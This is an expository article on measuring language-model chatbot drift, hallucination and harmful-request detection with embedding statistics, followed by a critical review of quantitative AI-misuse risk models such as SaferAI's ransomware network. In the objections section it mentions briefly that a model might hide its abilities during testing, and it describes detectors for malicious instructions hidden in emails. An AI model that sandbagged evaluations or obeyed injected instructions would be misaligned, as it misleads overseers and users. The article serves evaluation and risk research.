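Suppose two of last month's questions have embeddings (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28), and two of this week's have embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity is 0.84 between last month's questions, 0.96 between this week's, and 0.67 on average between a question from last month and one from this week, so MMD² is 0.84 + 0.96 − 2 × 0.67 = 0.46.

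A permutation test shows whether chance could explain a value that large. The tester repeatedly shuffles the questions into two new batches and recalculates MMD². If nothing has changed, the questions are exchangeable and the real split should look like any other. Four questions can form two pairs in three ways, and the other two ways give 0.16 and 0.19. The real split gives the highest value, but it would do so one time in three by chance, so the p-value is 1/3. The pharmacy would need far more questions to conclude anything.

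With large batches, the p-value has the opposite problem. At 20,000 questions a day, even a trivial change would produce a tiny p-value. *CondRelBench* (2026) used this test to compare medical text from PubMed, posts from Reddit and synthetic text. All three comparisons gave a p-value of 0.002997, the lowest possible with 1,000 shuffles after correcting for three comparisons (3 × 1/1,001). The p-values therefore showed that every pair differed, but not which pair differed most. For this reason, a report should also give the size of the MMD. A pharmacy that ran the test daily would also have to allow for repeated checks.

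### The spread of repeated answers

Testers can also ask one question many times and measure how much the meaning of the answers varies. One way is to average the cosine distance over all pairs of answers, which gives 0.30 for the four reference answers above. Another is to group answers that mean the same thing and calculate the entropy of the groups,

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If the chatbot says five times that the two remedies are safe together and five times that they aren't, H is 1. The quantity 2^H can be read as an effective number of meanings, here two. If all ten answers agree, H is 0, whether they are right or wrong.

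A wide spread of meanings across repeated answers to a question is a useful sign that the model is guessing. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) cites an AUC of 0.79 for entropy over meanings, which measures this spread. The AUC is the probability that a metric ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The method requires 5 to 20 answers per question, which would multiply the pharmacy's computing bill.

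Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, test whether changing a prompt or a model affects what the model writes. They sample the same number of answers before and after the change, then compare the cosine similarities between pairs of old answers with those between old and new answers. To get a p-value, they shuffle the answers and recalculate both sets of similarities. Shuffling the similarities directly would be wrong, because one odd answer affects many of them at once. A low p-value is evidence that the meaning has shifted, while a high one means only that the test detected no shift with this embedding.

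### Changed inputs, changed responses and more harm

Someone who reports a large embedding distance may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | What to compare | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs changed | This week's questions with a reference batch | A test that allows for chance |
| Responses changed | Old and new answers to the same fixed questions | Several answers to each question |
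| Harm rose | Harm rates at small and large distances | Labelled answers |

The second claim requires a fixed set of questions, because live answers also change when customers ask about something new. Only the third claim is about risk. To support it, the pharmacy would label random samples of answers at several distances, check that the share of harmful answers rises with distance, and repeat the check on later data.

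Lamaakal and colleagues build this separation into their controller. It bounds the error rate using only labelled cases, and uses MMD and other signals to estimate the probability of each of four situations: no drift, new kinds of input, a changed relation between inputs and correct answers, and a change in one subgroup.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured how well input drift predicts worse answers. They trained small models on WildChat prompts from one period, group of users or place, and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a second model, trained on prompts like the test prompts, and chose the better answer in each pair. They measured drift with MAUVE, an embedding-based score that is near 1 when two batches of prompts are alike. Random batches scored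 0.96.

| What changed | MAUVE | Lost to the rival | Beat the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 88% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Within the time comparisons, longer gaps brought both more drift and more losses, so the drift measure was informative there. It is misleading across the rows, because a change of user group produced less drift than a change of period but twice the loss rate. Part of that difference comes from the design, since the rival's training data in the time comparisons covered the same earlier months as well as later ones. The losses also measure the quality of answers relative to a rival and do not measure harm directly.

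### Tests on false answers

A natural metric for a chatbot that answers from documents is the distance between its answer and the closest document. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, combined this distance with two related scores and used conformal calibration to set a cut-off that catches about 95% of hallucinations. The table shows how many correct answers this cut-off wrongly flagged.

| Test set | Source of the false answers | False positives |
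|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Answers by six models | 88% |
| HaluEval | Answers by ChatGPT | 100% |

Swapped answers are easy to detect because they respond to a different question. On HaluEval, false answers had an average score of 0.33 and correct ones 0.30, with a standard deviation of over 0.1 in each group. A cut-off low enough to catch 95% of the false answers therefore flagged the correct ones too. Embedding distance alone also had a 100% false positive rate, even with a large commercial embedding model from OpenAI.

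A language model acting as judge wrongly flagged only 7% of the correct HaluEval answers, compared with 100% for embeddings. But the judge caught 67% of the false answers, whereas the embedding result is for a 95% detection rate. Sinha estimates that at 67% detection, embeddings would still wrongly flag about 78% of correct answers, so the judge does better, but by less than the first comparison suggests. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-4 named in the paper's abstract.

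Some of the other figures are imprecise. The RAGTruth result is based on 65 correct answers, which gives an interval of 77% to 94.5%. About 92% of the 238 WikiBio texts contained hallucinations, so the 50% figure is based on at most about 19 correct texts and could plausibly be from 30% to 70%.

Marín reports a much better result on HaluEval, an AUC of 0.941, using only the similarity between the answer and the question. Sinha compared answers with documents, so the two results don't contradict each other. But Marín argues that the high score is partly an artefact. Researchers instructed ChatGPT to write HaluEval's false answers, and text written under that instruction carries traces that ordinary mistakes lack.

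To avoid those traces, Marín had a person without expert knowledge answer 212 questions from memory, which produced false answers of about the same length as the correct ones. Four embedding models placed the correct answer closer to the question than the false one in 69% to 78% of pairs, compared with 88% to 97% on HaluEval. Guessing would give 50%. All the false answers came from one person, so the exact figures may not generalise.

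On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the AUC was 0.365, which is worse than guessing, because the false answers tended to be closer to the question than the true ones. Marín notes that the true answers are longer and more hedged than the false ones.

### Why false statements lie close to true ones

Developers usually train an embedding model on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. Training moves the vectors of each pair closer together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. The model can do this well by picking up topic, vocabulary and sentence structure, which a fluent false text can share with a true one, and training doesn't check whether a text is true. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both the right kind of answer, an Australian city, so Marín expects their embeddings to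 be almost equally close to the question's.

Negation causes a similar problem, since one small word reverses the meaning and leaves the topic unchanged. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the headline than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. One model gave similarities of 0.94 for the negation and 0.82 for the paraphrase. Across a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase was closer than the negation in 77% of cases. A metric is of little use to a pharmacy if, in even a small share of cases, it confuses "you can take these together" with "you can't take these together".

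Text vectors sometimes do contain information about negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied models that embed both images and text and found that adding "not" moves the text vector in a fairly consistent direction, but the ordinary similarity score doesn't use this shift. Cao improved results by giving more weight to the dimensions that respond to negation. A classifier trained on embeddings may therefore succeed where a plain distance fails, but it needs labels and can learn the wrong feature. Marín trained one on TruthfulQA that reached an AUC of 0.731, apparently by recognising the style of the true answers.

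### Tests on harmful requests

Embeddings do better when harmful texts share a subject or style. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HoloAegis*, sort labelled requests into clusters and store the centre of each cluster as an anchor, with up to 300 safe anchors and 300 unsafe ones. For a request q and a set of anchors A, they calculate

U(q, A) = −τ × log( average of e^((q · a − 1)/τ) over the ten anchors a nearest to q ),

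with τ = 0.05. All vectors have length 1, so with a single anchor this is just the cosine distance. With ten, the nearest anchors count most. The safety score is U for the unsafe anchors minus U for the safe ones, and a low score means that the request resembles known unsafe requests.

The table gives AUCs for HoloAegis and for WildGuard, a language model with 7 billion parameters trained to detect harmful text.

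| Test set | HoloAegis | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (toxic messages to chatbots) | 0.962 | 0.963 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.987 | 0.789 |
| XSTest (unsafe requests and safe ones that sound unsafe) | 0.625 | 0.982 |

The XSTest result follows from the method, because a harmless question like "How do I kill a process on my computer?" shares words with violent requests and its embedding may lie among them. The AUC fell from 0.731 with 30 anchors to 0.625 with 300.

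The HarmBench result is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues don't say where the harmless comparison requests came from. If they came from another source, the score may partly reflect differences in style. The anchors also came from labelled data in each benchmark, so the test requests resembled the stored examples more than a new attack would. On another set, of 400 hallucination cases, HoloAegis had a perfect AUC of 1.000, which is a reason to suspect that some superficial feature reveals the answer. The current version of the paper, from September, replaces a table in the first version whose numbers couldn't be traced to any records.

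Li and colleagues tried passing borderline requests to WildGuard. This raised the AUC on XSTest to 0.94, but 96% of the requests went to WildGuard. On HarmBench, the same rule lowered the AUC from 0.99 to 0.84 because WildGuard was the weaker classifier there. They recommend deciding in advance which method handles each kind of request.

A classifier with a high AUC can still create a heavy review workload when harm is rare. At a setting that catches 90% of toxic messages in ToxicChat, HoloAegis wrongly flags 10.8% of non-toxic messages. At those rates, the pharmacy would review about 2,160 harmless conversations a day to catch roughly one harmful answer every two days.

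### Stability of a model's internal geometry

A tester with access to a model's internal vectors can check whether the model itself has changed. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) proposes a measure of stability called Shesha. The tester embeds a set of texts, splits the embedding dimensions at random into two halves, and uses each half to calculate the distance between every pair of texts. Shesha is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances, averaged over 30 splits. A value near 1 means both halves rank the pairs by distance in nearly the same order.

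To measure drift between two versions of a model, Raju correlates the distances from one version with those from the other and subtracts the result from 1. Across 23 models before and after instruction tuning (training to follow instructions), average drift was 25.1%, while CKA, a standard measure of similarity between representations, gave 12.9%. Nobody knows the true amount of change, so the larger number isn't necessarily more accurate. Drift also doesn't measure whether a change is good or bad. Instruction tuning often makes a model safer, so a large drift can accompany an improvement.

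Raju also added increasing noise to 26 embedding models and tracked how well a classifier could tell positive from negative film reviews. Drift rose with the loss of accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.927, against 0.937 for CKA. With a 5% threshold, the new measure gave an earlier warning than CKA for 19 models and tied on the other seven. But a fixed threshold favours whichever measure produces larger numbers. In a separate test without a fixed threshold, their AUCs were 0.990 and 0.987, which is hardly a difference. A third measure, Procrustes distance, reacted earlier still, but raised false alarms in 44% of cases where accuracy had barely changed, compared with 7.3% for the other two. (A figure caption in the paper gives 38.7% and 6.5%.)

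These results support using Shesha to detect changes in a model, but they don't show that it detects harm, because Raju tested it against accuracy on film reviews and against artificial noise.

### Response distributions in bank risk management

Banks already have to test how their models respond to changed inputs. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, adapted this practice to language models in October. They ask the same question many times, group answers that mean the same, and record each group's share. They then reword the question, add details about the user or describe a stressful situation, and measure how far the shares move. Their main measure is the total variation distance,

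D = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of group i before and after the change. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. They also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and has the same range. They grouped the answers by hand, though they note that clustering could do it automatically.

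In one test, a small Gemini model was asked for the best album ever, 50 times per condition. At the lowest temperature, it named *The Dark Side of the Moon* 90% of the time. When the user was American, this fell to 36%, a distance of 0.54. When the user was a woman, it rose to 100%, a distance of 0.10. The first change is far too large to be chance, but the second could be, because two sets of 50 answers from the same distribution would often differ by 0.05 or more.

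In another example, the model had to rate a borrower who was medium risk under the stated rules. Some wordings led it to answer "high risk". One wording asked for the rating before the reason, and some answers began with the wrong rating and corrected it later. These answers counted as errors if only the first rating was used, but every answer to that wording was correct when read in full. The rule for grouping answers can therefore change the result as much as the model does.

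The distance treats all changes alike. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot answers the paracetamol question in three ways.

| Answer | Original wording | Rewording A | Rewording B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the pharmacist | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| No, don't combine them | 9% | 29% | 0% |
| Yes, take both | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Distance from the original | | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Rewording B's distance is less than half of A's, but it produces ten times as many dangerous answers as the original. Garcia-Lorite and Merino allow for this by adding up the shares of undesirable answers, or by assigning costs and calculating the expected loss. The method then measures risk, based on the labels and any assigned costs. Banks have little official guidance on such tests. SR 26-2, the 2026 US supervisory guidance on model risk, excludes generative AI because it is new and changing quickly.

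### Making two firms' figures comparable

Different embedding models can give quite different distances for the same texts. Cao found that sentence pairs people considered unrelated mostly had similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, but in one family of models the range was 0.6 to 1. Two firms that use the same cut-off of 0.7 with different models could therefore classify the same texts differently. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) likewise notes that the measured drift in malware depends on how the analyst represents the samples. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) found that 11 models shared general geometric properties, but that the size of the signals varied with the model's design.

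Setting the threshold by a common rule helps only partly. In *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked for malicious instructions hidden in emails by measuring the distance between each email and a clean version of it. They tuned four embedding models for the task and set each model's threshold by the same rule, with a 3% limit on false positives. The actual false positive rates ranged from 1.7% to 5.5%, and the share of attacks caught ranged from 82% to 95%. HoloAegis was less sensitive to the choice of embedding model, with AUCs between 0.957 and 0.961 for four models on ToxicChat. But an AUC depends only on how a metric ranks texts, so two models with equal AUCs can still need different thresholds.

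The z-score also depends on the reference set. In the two-dimensional example, an answer at distance 0.40 had a z-score of 3.5. At a firm with more varied reference answers, with a mean distance of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the same distance would give a z-score of only 2. A firm could avoid alarms by including odd answers in its reference set, or by updating the set every week, which would hide slow drift.

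A regulator who wanted comparable figures would have to fix at least:

- the embedding model and its exact version, and whether firms embed whole answers or single sentences;
- the reference texts and the rule for updating them;
- the formula, including the kernel for MMD, and the number of texts in each batch;
- the fixed questions, the number of answers to each and the sampling temperature, for any claim about changed responses;
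- a labelled set of real failures, and the detection rate at which firms report false positives.

The first four would make measurements of change comparable. Comparing risk also requires the labelled set, with failures from each firm's type of use. A distance that separates toxic messages from polite ones at one firm may be useless for detecting wrong doses at another. The regulator would also have to update the set as models and customers change. A firm with enough labels to show that its distance tracks harm could use those labels to estimate its failure rate directly. The distance would still be useful between labelling rounds for choosing which conversations a pharmacist should read first.

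## Risk models that link model behaviour to harm

A risk model is a causal chain from a model's behaviour to harm in the world, with a probability or size for each link. The pharmacy already has a short one, which links its chatbot's 212 harmful answers a year to one liver injury in ten years. Most metrics for language models count harmful answers without estimating the harm that results.

The chain is longer when people misuse a model. A criminal has to choose a victim, break into its network, take control of its computers and get paid. A language model may help a lot with one of these steps and not at all with another. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model and criticise developers for stopping at the scores.

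### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has published a six-step method for building such chains in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025).

1. Define the scenarios. Each one combines an attacker, a target and a kind of attack. Existing lists of these give 560 combinations for cyberattacks, and the analysts keep a few that are plausible, have happened often and could become easier with AI.
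2. Split each scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.
3. Estimate the baseline, which is the value of each parameter if attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do. The team uses benchmarks because they are cheap and work for any model. Trials that compare people with and without AI would be more informative, but they cost more and go out of date with the model tested.
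5. Map the indicators to the parameters. Experts look at a benchmark task and estimate each parameter on the assumption that this is the hardest task the AI can reliably solve.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation to get a distribution for the yearly loss.

In the second step, smaller attack steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark. But if each expert imagines a different way of carrying out a step, the combined estimates may describe an attack that nobody would make.

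Experts also review the baseline figures. To check that one reviewer was paying attention, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a reviewer who caught only 37% of such errors would still catch all three about 5% of the time.

### A ransomware model, link by link

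*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. One model covers attacks by gangs of about ten people on firms with yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The gangs use ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

The baseline has ten such gangs. The researchers guessed that there were 700 ransomware groups of all sizes and assumed that about 200 were ten-member gangs. They assumed that 40% of these gangs targeted firms of this size, that 40% of the gangs targeting such firms both stole and locked data, and that 29% of the gangs doing both broke in through a software flaw.

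The researchers estimate that each gang makes about 200 attempts a year. Three methods gave 150, 350 and 400, and they chose a figure near the lowest.

An attempt succeeds only if every step does. The five hardest steps, with their chances of success, are getting into the network (60%), running malicious code (50%), gaining an administrator's rights (70%), spreading to other machines (65%) and locking the files (80%). Multiplying these probabilities gives 10.9%, and including four easier steps lowers the result to 6.4%.

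A success costs the victim about $0.8 million. Most of this is the cost of recovery, and the rest is an average ransom that allows for the 70% of victims who don't pay. The expected loss is then

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

Now suppose that AI brings in two more gangs, lets each make 20% more attempts, and raises the chance of getting into a network from 60% to 75%. (These changes are invented.)

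| Link | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 240 | 1.2 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 8% | 1.25 |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | 1 |
| Expected loss per year | $102 million | $184 million | 1.8 |

No link grew by more than 25%, but the loss grew by 80%. The extra $82 million is the marginal risk from AI. SaferAI calls the increase in a parameter or in the total "uplift".

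Errors multiply in the same way. The researchers' plausible range for the number of gangs in the baseline is 1 to 40. With the other links fixed, the expected loss ranges from $10 million to $410 million, so the roughly 40-fold uncertainty in this one link carries over in full to the result.

Errors in the links partly cancel if they are independent. Suppose each of the four links has a 90% range from a third of its central value to three times that value, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The 90% range for the loss is then from a ninth to nine times the central value, or $11 million to $920 million. But if all four estimates were three times too low, the loss estimate would be 81 times too low.

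The mean loss in this example is about $250 million, even though the central value is $102 million, because errors on the high side add more dollars than errors on the low side remove. An analyst who multiplies best guesses would understate the expected loss by more than half.

### Combining estimates in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show what each one depends on. In SaferAI's networks, arrows run from a benchmark score to the parameters and from there to the yearly loss. When an analyst enters a new model's score, the software updates the parameters and the loss, so the analyst doesn't have to question the experts again.

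The network combines steps in three ways. If an attacker needs two steps, it multiplies their probabilities. If either of two independent routes is enough, and they have a 40% and a 30% chance of success, an attacker who can try both has a 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58%, chance of succeeding. An attacker who can try only one has a chance between 30% and 40%, depending on which route they choose.

The software uses Monte Carlo simulation to carry the uncertainty in the parameters through to the loss. It draws a value for every parameter from the range an expert gave, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times. Each draw uses only one expert's estimates. To see why, suppose one expert thinks AI doubles all four parameters and another thinks it changes none of them. Drawing from one expert at a time gives a loss of either 1 or 16 times the baseline, with a mean of 8.5. Mixing their estimates within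 a draw gives a mean of about 5, and most of the draws would match neither expert's view.

The networks leave out some dependencies. For example, a higher chance of success should attract more attackers, but Murray and colleagues don't model that link. In the worked example, if the higher success rate also drew in 25% more gangs, the loss would rise from $184 million to $230 million.

### The cyber study

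The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve. They compare the baseline with two levels of AI capability. The first matches the best scores known in October 2025, which were 55% on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition tasks, and 12.5% on BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. At the second level, the AI can solve nearly everything in both benchmarks.

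Experts estimated parameters of the ransomware model through a Delphi process, in which they make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached, nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten parameters at each of five levels of AI. A set consisted of a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. Forecasters with good records led the discussion between rounds.

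Some participants in the discussion pointed out obstacles that a benchmark can't measure. Some ransomware organisations demand a deposit from new partners, and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if it comes from a well-known gang. Because these obstacles aren't technical, AI might not lead to many new gangs. Others replied that criminals could use old, freely available ransomware and work alone.

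The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement over quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

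Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five kinds of security specialist, estimated the AI's effect in the other eight risk models in place of a human panel. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. The AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest relative increase for phishing. More capable AI raised the loss further, and no single parameter accounted for most of the rise across scenarios.

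The table gives the language model's estimates for the ransomware scenario.

| | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs, AI of October 2025 | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attempts per gang per year, AI of October 2025 | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Chance of success, AI of October 2025 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Yearly loss, AI of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
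| Yearly loss, AI that solves both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the range for the AI of October 2025 is about 200 times the bottom. The $103 million figure isn't comparable with the $102 million baseline, because it is the peak of a simulated distribution and the baseline is a product of best guesses.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated loss fell when attackers got AI. The language model argued that the tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the researchers also found a statistical cause. For quantities such as the number of gangs, they use a distribution whose mean is

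(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

An estimate with a range of 1 to 40 and a most likely value of 10 has a mean of 13.5. If an estimator then says that AI raises the most likely value to 11 but gives a narrower range of 8 to 14, the model's mean falls to 11, even though the estimator meant to report an increase.

### Human and language-model estimators

The ransomware scenario is the only one that both the human panel and the language model estimated. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the panel's on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying two quantities that are each 70% too low makes the total about 11 times too low, and the panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times higher than the language model's. The researchers conclude that the other eight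 risk models may systematically underestimate the risk.

The human experts' distributions also had longer tails for more capable AI, as expected for systems nobody had seen yet. The language model's uncertainty showed no clear pattern. The model sometimes even predicted less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, although its instructions specified that this AI could solve all the easier tasks too.

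In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested whether panels of language models can make good estimates. A human Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months. In their version, one language model plays several experts, a mediator summarises the arguments, and the experts revise their answers.

Nobody can observe the true chance that a certain kind of attack succeeds, so Lorenz and Fritz instead tested a panel of five simulated experts on benchmark scores, which are known. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to predict it from the other agents' scores. On three benchmarks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.91 to 0.98 for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Their predictions were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the average of the other scores.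 The panels lost most of this accuracy when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so they had been using what they knew about the agents.

The panels were poor at judging their own uncertainty. The true score fell within the experts' plausible ranges in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. A simulation that treated such ranges as 90% intervals would produce too narrow a distribution.

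The test is also easier than the real task. Predicting one benchmark score from similar ones is weak evidence that a panel can predict the number of ransomware gangs. Lorenz and Fritz compared their panels with human experts in three earlier studies, two on cyberattacks and one on rising sea levels, and found that they agreed on most quantities. They differed most on long-range forecasts and open-ended counts. The cyber study had the same trouble with counts, so humans should estimate those, or at least check them most carefully.

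Panels of simulated experts are cheap enough to rerun to investigate a disagreement, whereas reconvening a human panel would usually be too expensive. In a ransomware study, the simulated experts differed consistently from the human ones on one question. Their written reasons showed that the wording was ambiguous, and a rerun with clearer wording gave consistent answers.

### Absolute estimates without a baseline

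SaferAI's method measures how much AI adds to an existing danger, but loss of control over AI has no earlier danger to serve as a baseline. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) instead provides a workbook that guides assessors in estimating the absolute risk of each scenario.

As Touzet and colleagues describe it, the assessor goes through the system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings let it do, and looks for hazards in each. The assessor then traces how each hazard could lead to harm, including the ways that harm could spread or grow, and estimates

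P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Multiplying invented values of 50%, 1% and 10% gives 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The assessor assigns such figures to broad likelihood bands and rates the severity of the harm on a six-level scale from marginal to globally catastrophic. A table gives the risk level for each combination of likelihood and severity.

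Where no data exist, giving a broad band is more honest than giving a precise figure, and bands can be applied to dangers that have never occurred. But they also hide changes in risk. A system could become nine times as dangerous and still stay within a band that runs from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Murray and colleagues add that such a thorough search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

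### Using a network to set a limit

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the limits that AI companies had set for themselves and found that they usually lacked a specific threat model. OpenAI's "High" level, for example, applies when a model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyberattacks, which doesn't indicate how much harm would follow. Jackson and colleagues want limits to be quantitative even when the estimates are uncertain, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one. They propose using Bayesian networks for this and give phishing as an example, but they don't recommend a particular limit.

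Suppose a regulator in the ransomware example limits the losses added by AI to $50 million a year. With the invented figures above, AI would add $82 million, so safeguards have to prevent about 39% of the increase. If the increase is proportional to the share of attackers who get unrestricted access to the model, the developer has to keep that share below 61%.

The regulator could also use the network to turn the limit into a test score. Suppose the experts' estimates imply an extra $20 million for an AI that can solve the second of five benchmark tasks, $45 million for the third and $110 million for the fourth. A model that can't solve the fourth task would then meet the limit without safeguards. Companies could use the same calculation to justify the score at which they set a risk tier under the EU Code of Practice.

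The rule also has to specify how to treat uncertainty. In the language model's ransomware estimates, the most likely value is far below a limit of $1 billion a year, but the 95th percentile is above it. If the regulator doesn't specify which value has to meet the limit, the developer gets to decide.

### Objections and replies

**Many attack steps need skills that the benchmarks barely test.** The cyber study used its two benchmarks for every parameter, although neither includes social engineering (tricking people), which phishing depends on. Phishing is also where the study found the largest increase. For ransom payments, the researchers chose Cybench because some of its tasks involve encryption, but they admit that neither benchmark is very informative about negotiation.

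The researchers also converted the benchmark score in a questionable way. The best agent on BountyBench had found five flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. The researchers added up these ranks and treated the agent as able to find the 14 easiest flaws, though it had found only two of those. They reply that experts consider what a score implies about broader abilities, and that better indicators can replace the two now used. That is a good reason to keep the structure of the risk model, but it doesn't make the present numbers more reliable. A language model that hid its abilities during testing would also lower the estimates for every step.

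**The experts have no established track record on these questions**, because few past estimates of AI's effect on crime exist to check. Their ranges were only somewhat wider when they disagreed with the group, with a correlation that averaged 0.38 and was close to zero for some experts. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps attackers. They also suggest comparing the risk models with data from security firms, but AI and crime are both changing so fast that it will be hard to attribute a trend to a particular level of AI capability.

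One reported case already suggests an error. The baseline implies about 13 successful attacks a year for a gang of ten. According to Jackson and colleagues, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations within a month. That was a different kind of extortion, and people heard about it because it was unusual. Still, it is a reason to re-examine the number of attempts, which was not the largest source of increased risk in any of the nine models.

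The nine scenarios may leave out the ones that matter most, because the selection favours attacks that have happened before. Murray and colleagues consider this reasonable for a forecast of about a year, since entirely new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over that period. The argument is weaker for longer forecasts. The nine scenarios also don't add up to the total cyber risk, because the researchers had to define each one narrowly enough to estimate. A developer could stay within a limit on all nine and still cause large losses through a scenario that wasn't included.

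Dollar figures look more precise than they are. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they published so that experts could pinpoint where they disagree. They believe the results are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. But the comparisons can also be wrong. In two scenarios, AI seemed to reduce the loss, partly because of how an estimator happened to state a range.

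The distributions also describe uncertainty about the average loss, and don't show how bad a single year or attack could be. Damage from cyberattacks probably has a long tail, with a few disasters making up much of the total. Calculating a tail summary such as CVaR would require modelling those disasters separately.

### The comparison with nuclear safety

SaferAI's researchers often point to the nuclear industry, which at first judged designs by fixed rules and later began estimating the probability of accidents as well. The turning point was the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 (WASH-1400). It combined event trees, which trace what could happen after a fault, with fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. It estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

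In 1978 a review group appointed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it found the summary misleading. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary. But the reviewers thought the method was sound and wanted regulators to use it more.

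Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a stuck valve and a series of operator errors. Analysts using traditional methods had concentrated on single large failures, such as a major pipe break, and had struggled to predict this kind of accident. According to Touzet and colleagues, the new methods were well suited to predicting such accidents, and their use spread.

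This history supports a modest version of SaferAI's case. WASH-1400 helped find weak points long before anyone could trust its overall probability, and the cyber models might be useful in the same way. The history does not support publishing a single headline figure, which was the least successful part of WASH-1400.

The comparison fails in other respects. Nuclear engineers know how a reactor works and have records of how often pumps and valves fail. Developers can't list the parts of a language model in this way, and criminals don't publish their failed attacks. Attackers also look for ways around safety systems, which mechanical parts don't do. WASH-1400 left out sabotage, whereas every scenario in the cyber study starts with a deliberate attacker.

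The nuclear and cyber studies also differ in scale. A later study of five US nuclear plants, NUREG-1150, used several hundred experts over several years, according to Lorenz and Fritz. The cyber study had nine experts for one model. Reactor designs stay in use for decades, so a slow study is still relevant when it is finished. The cyber study's assessment of current AI dates from October 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

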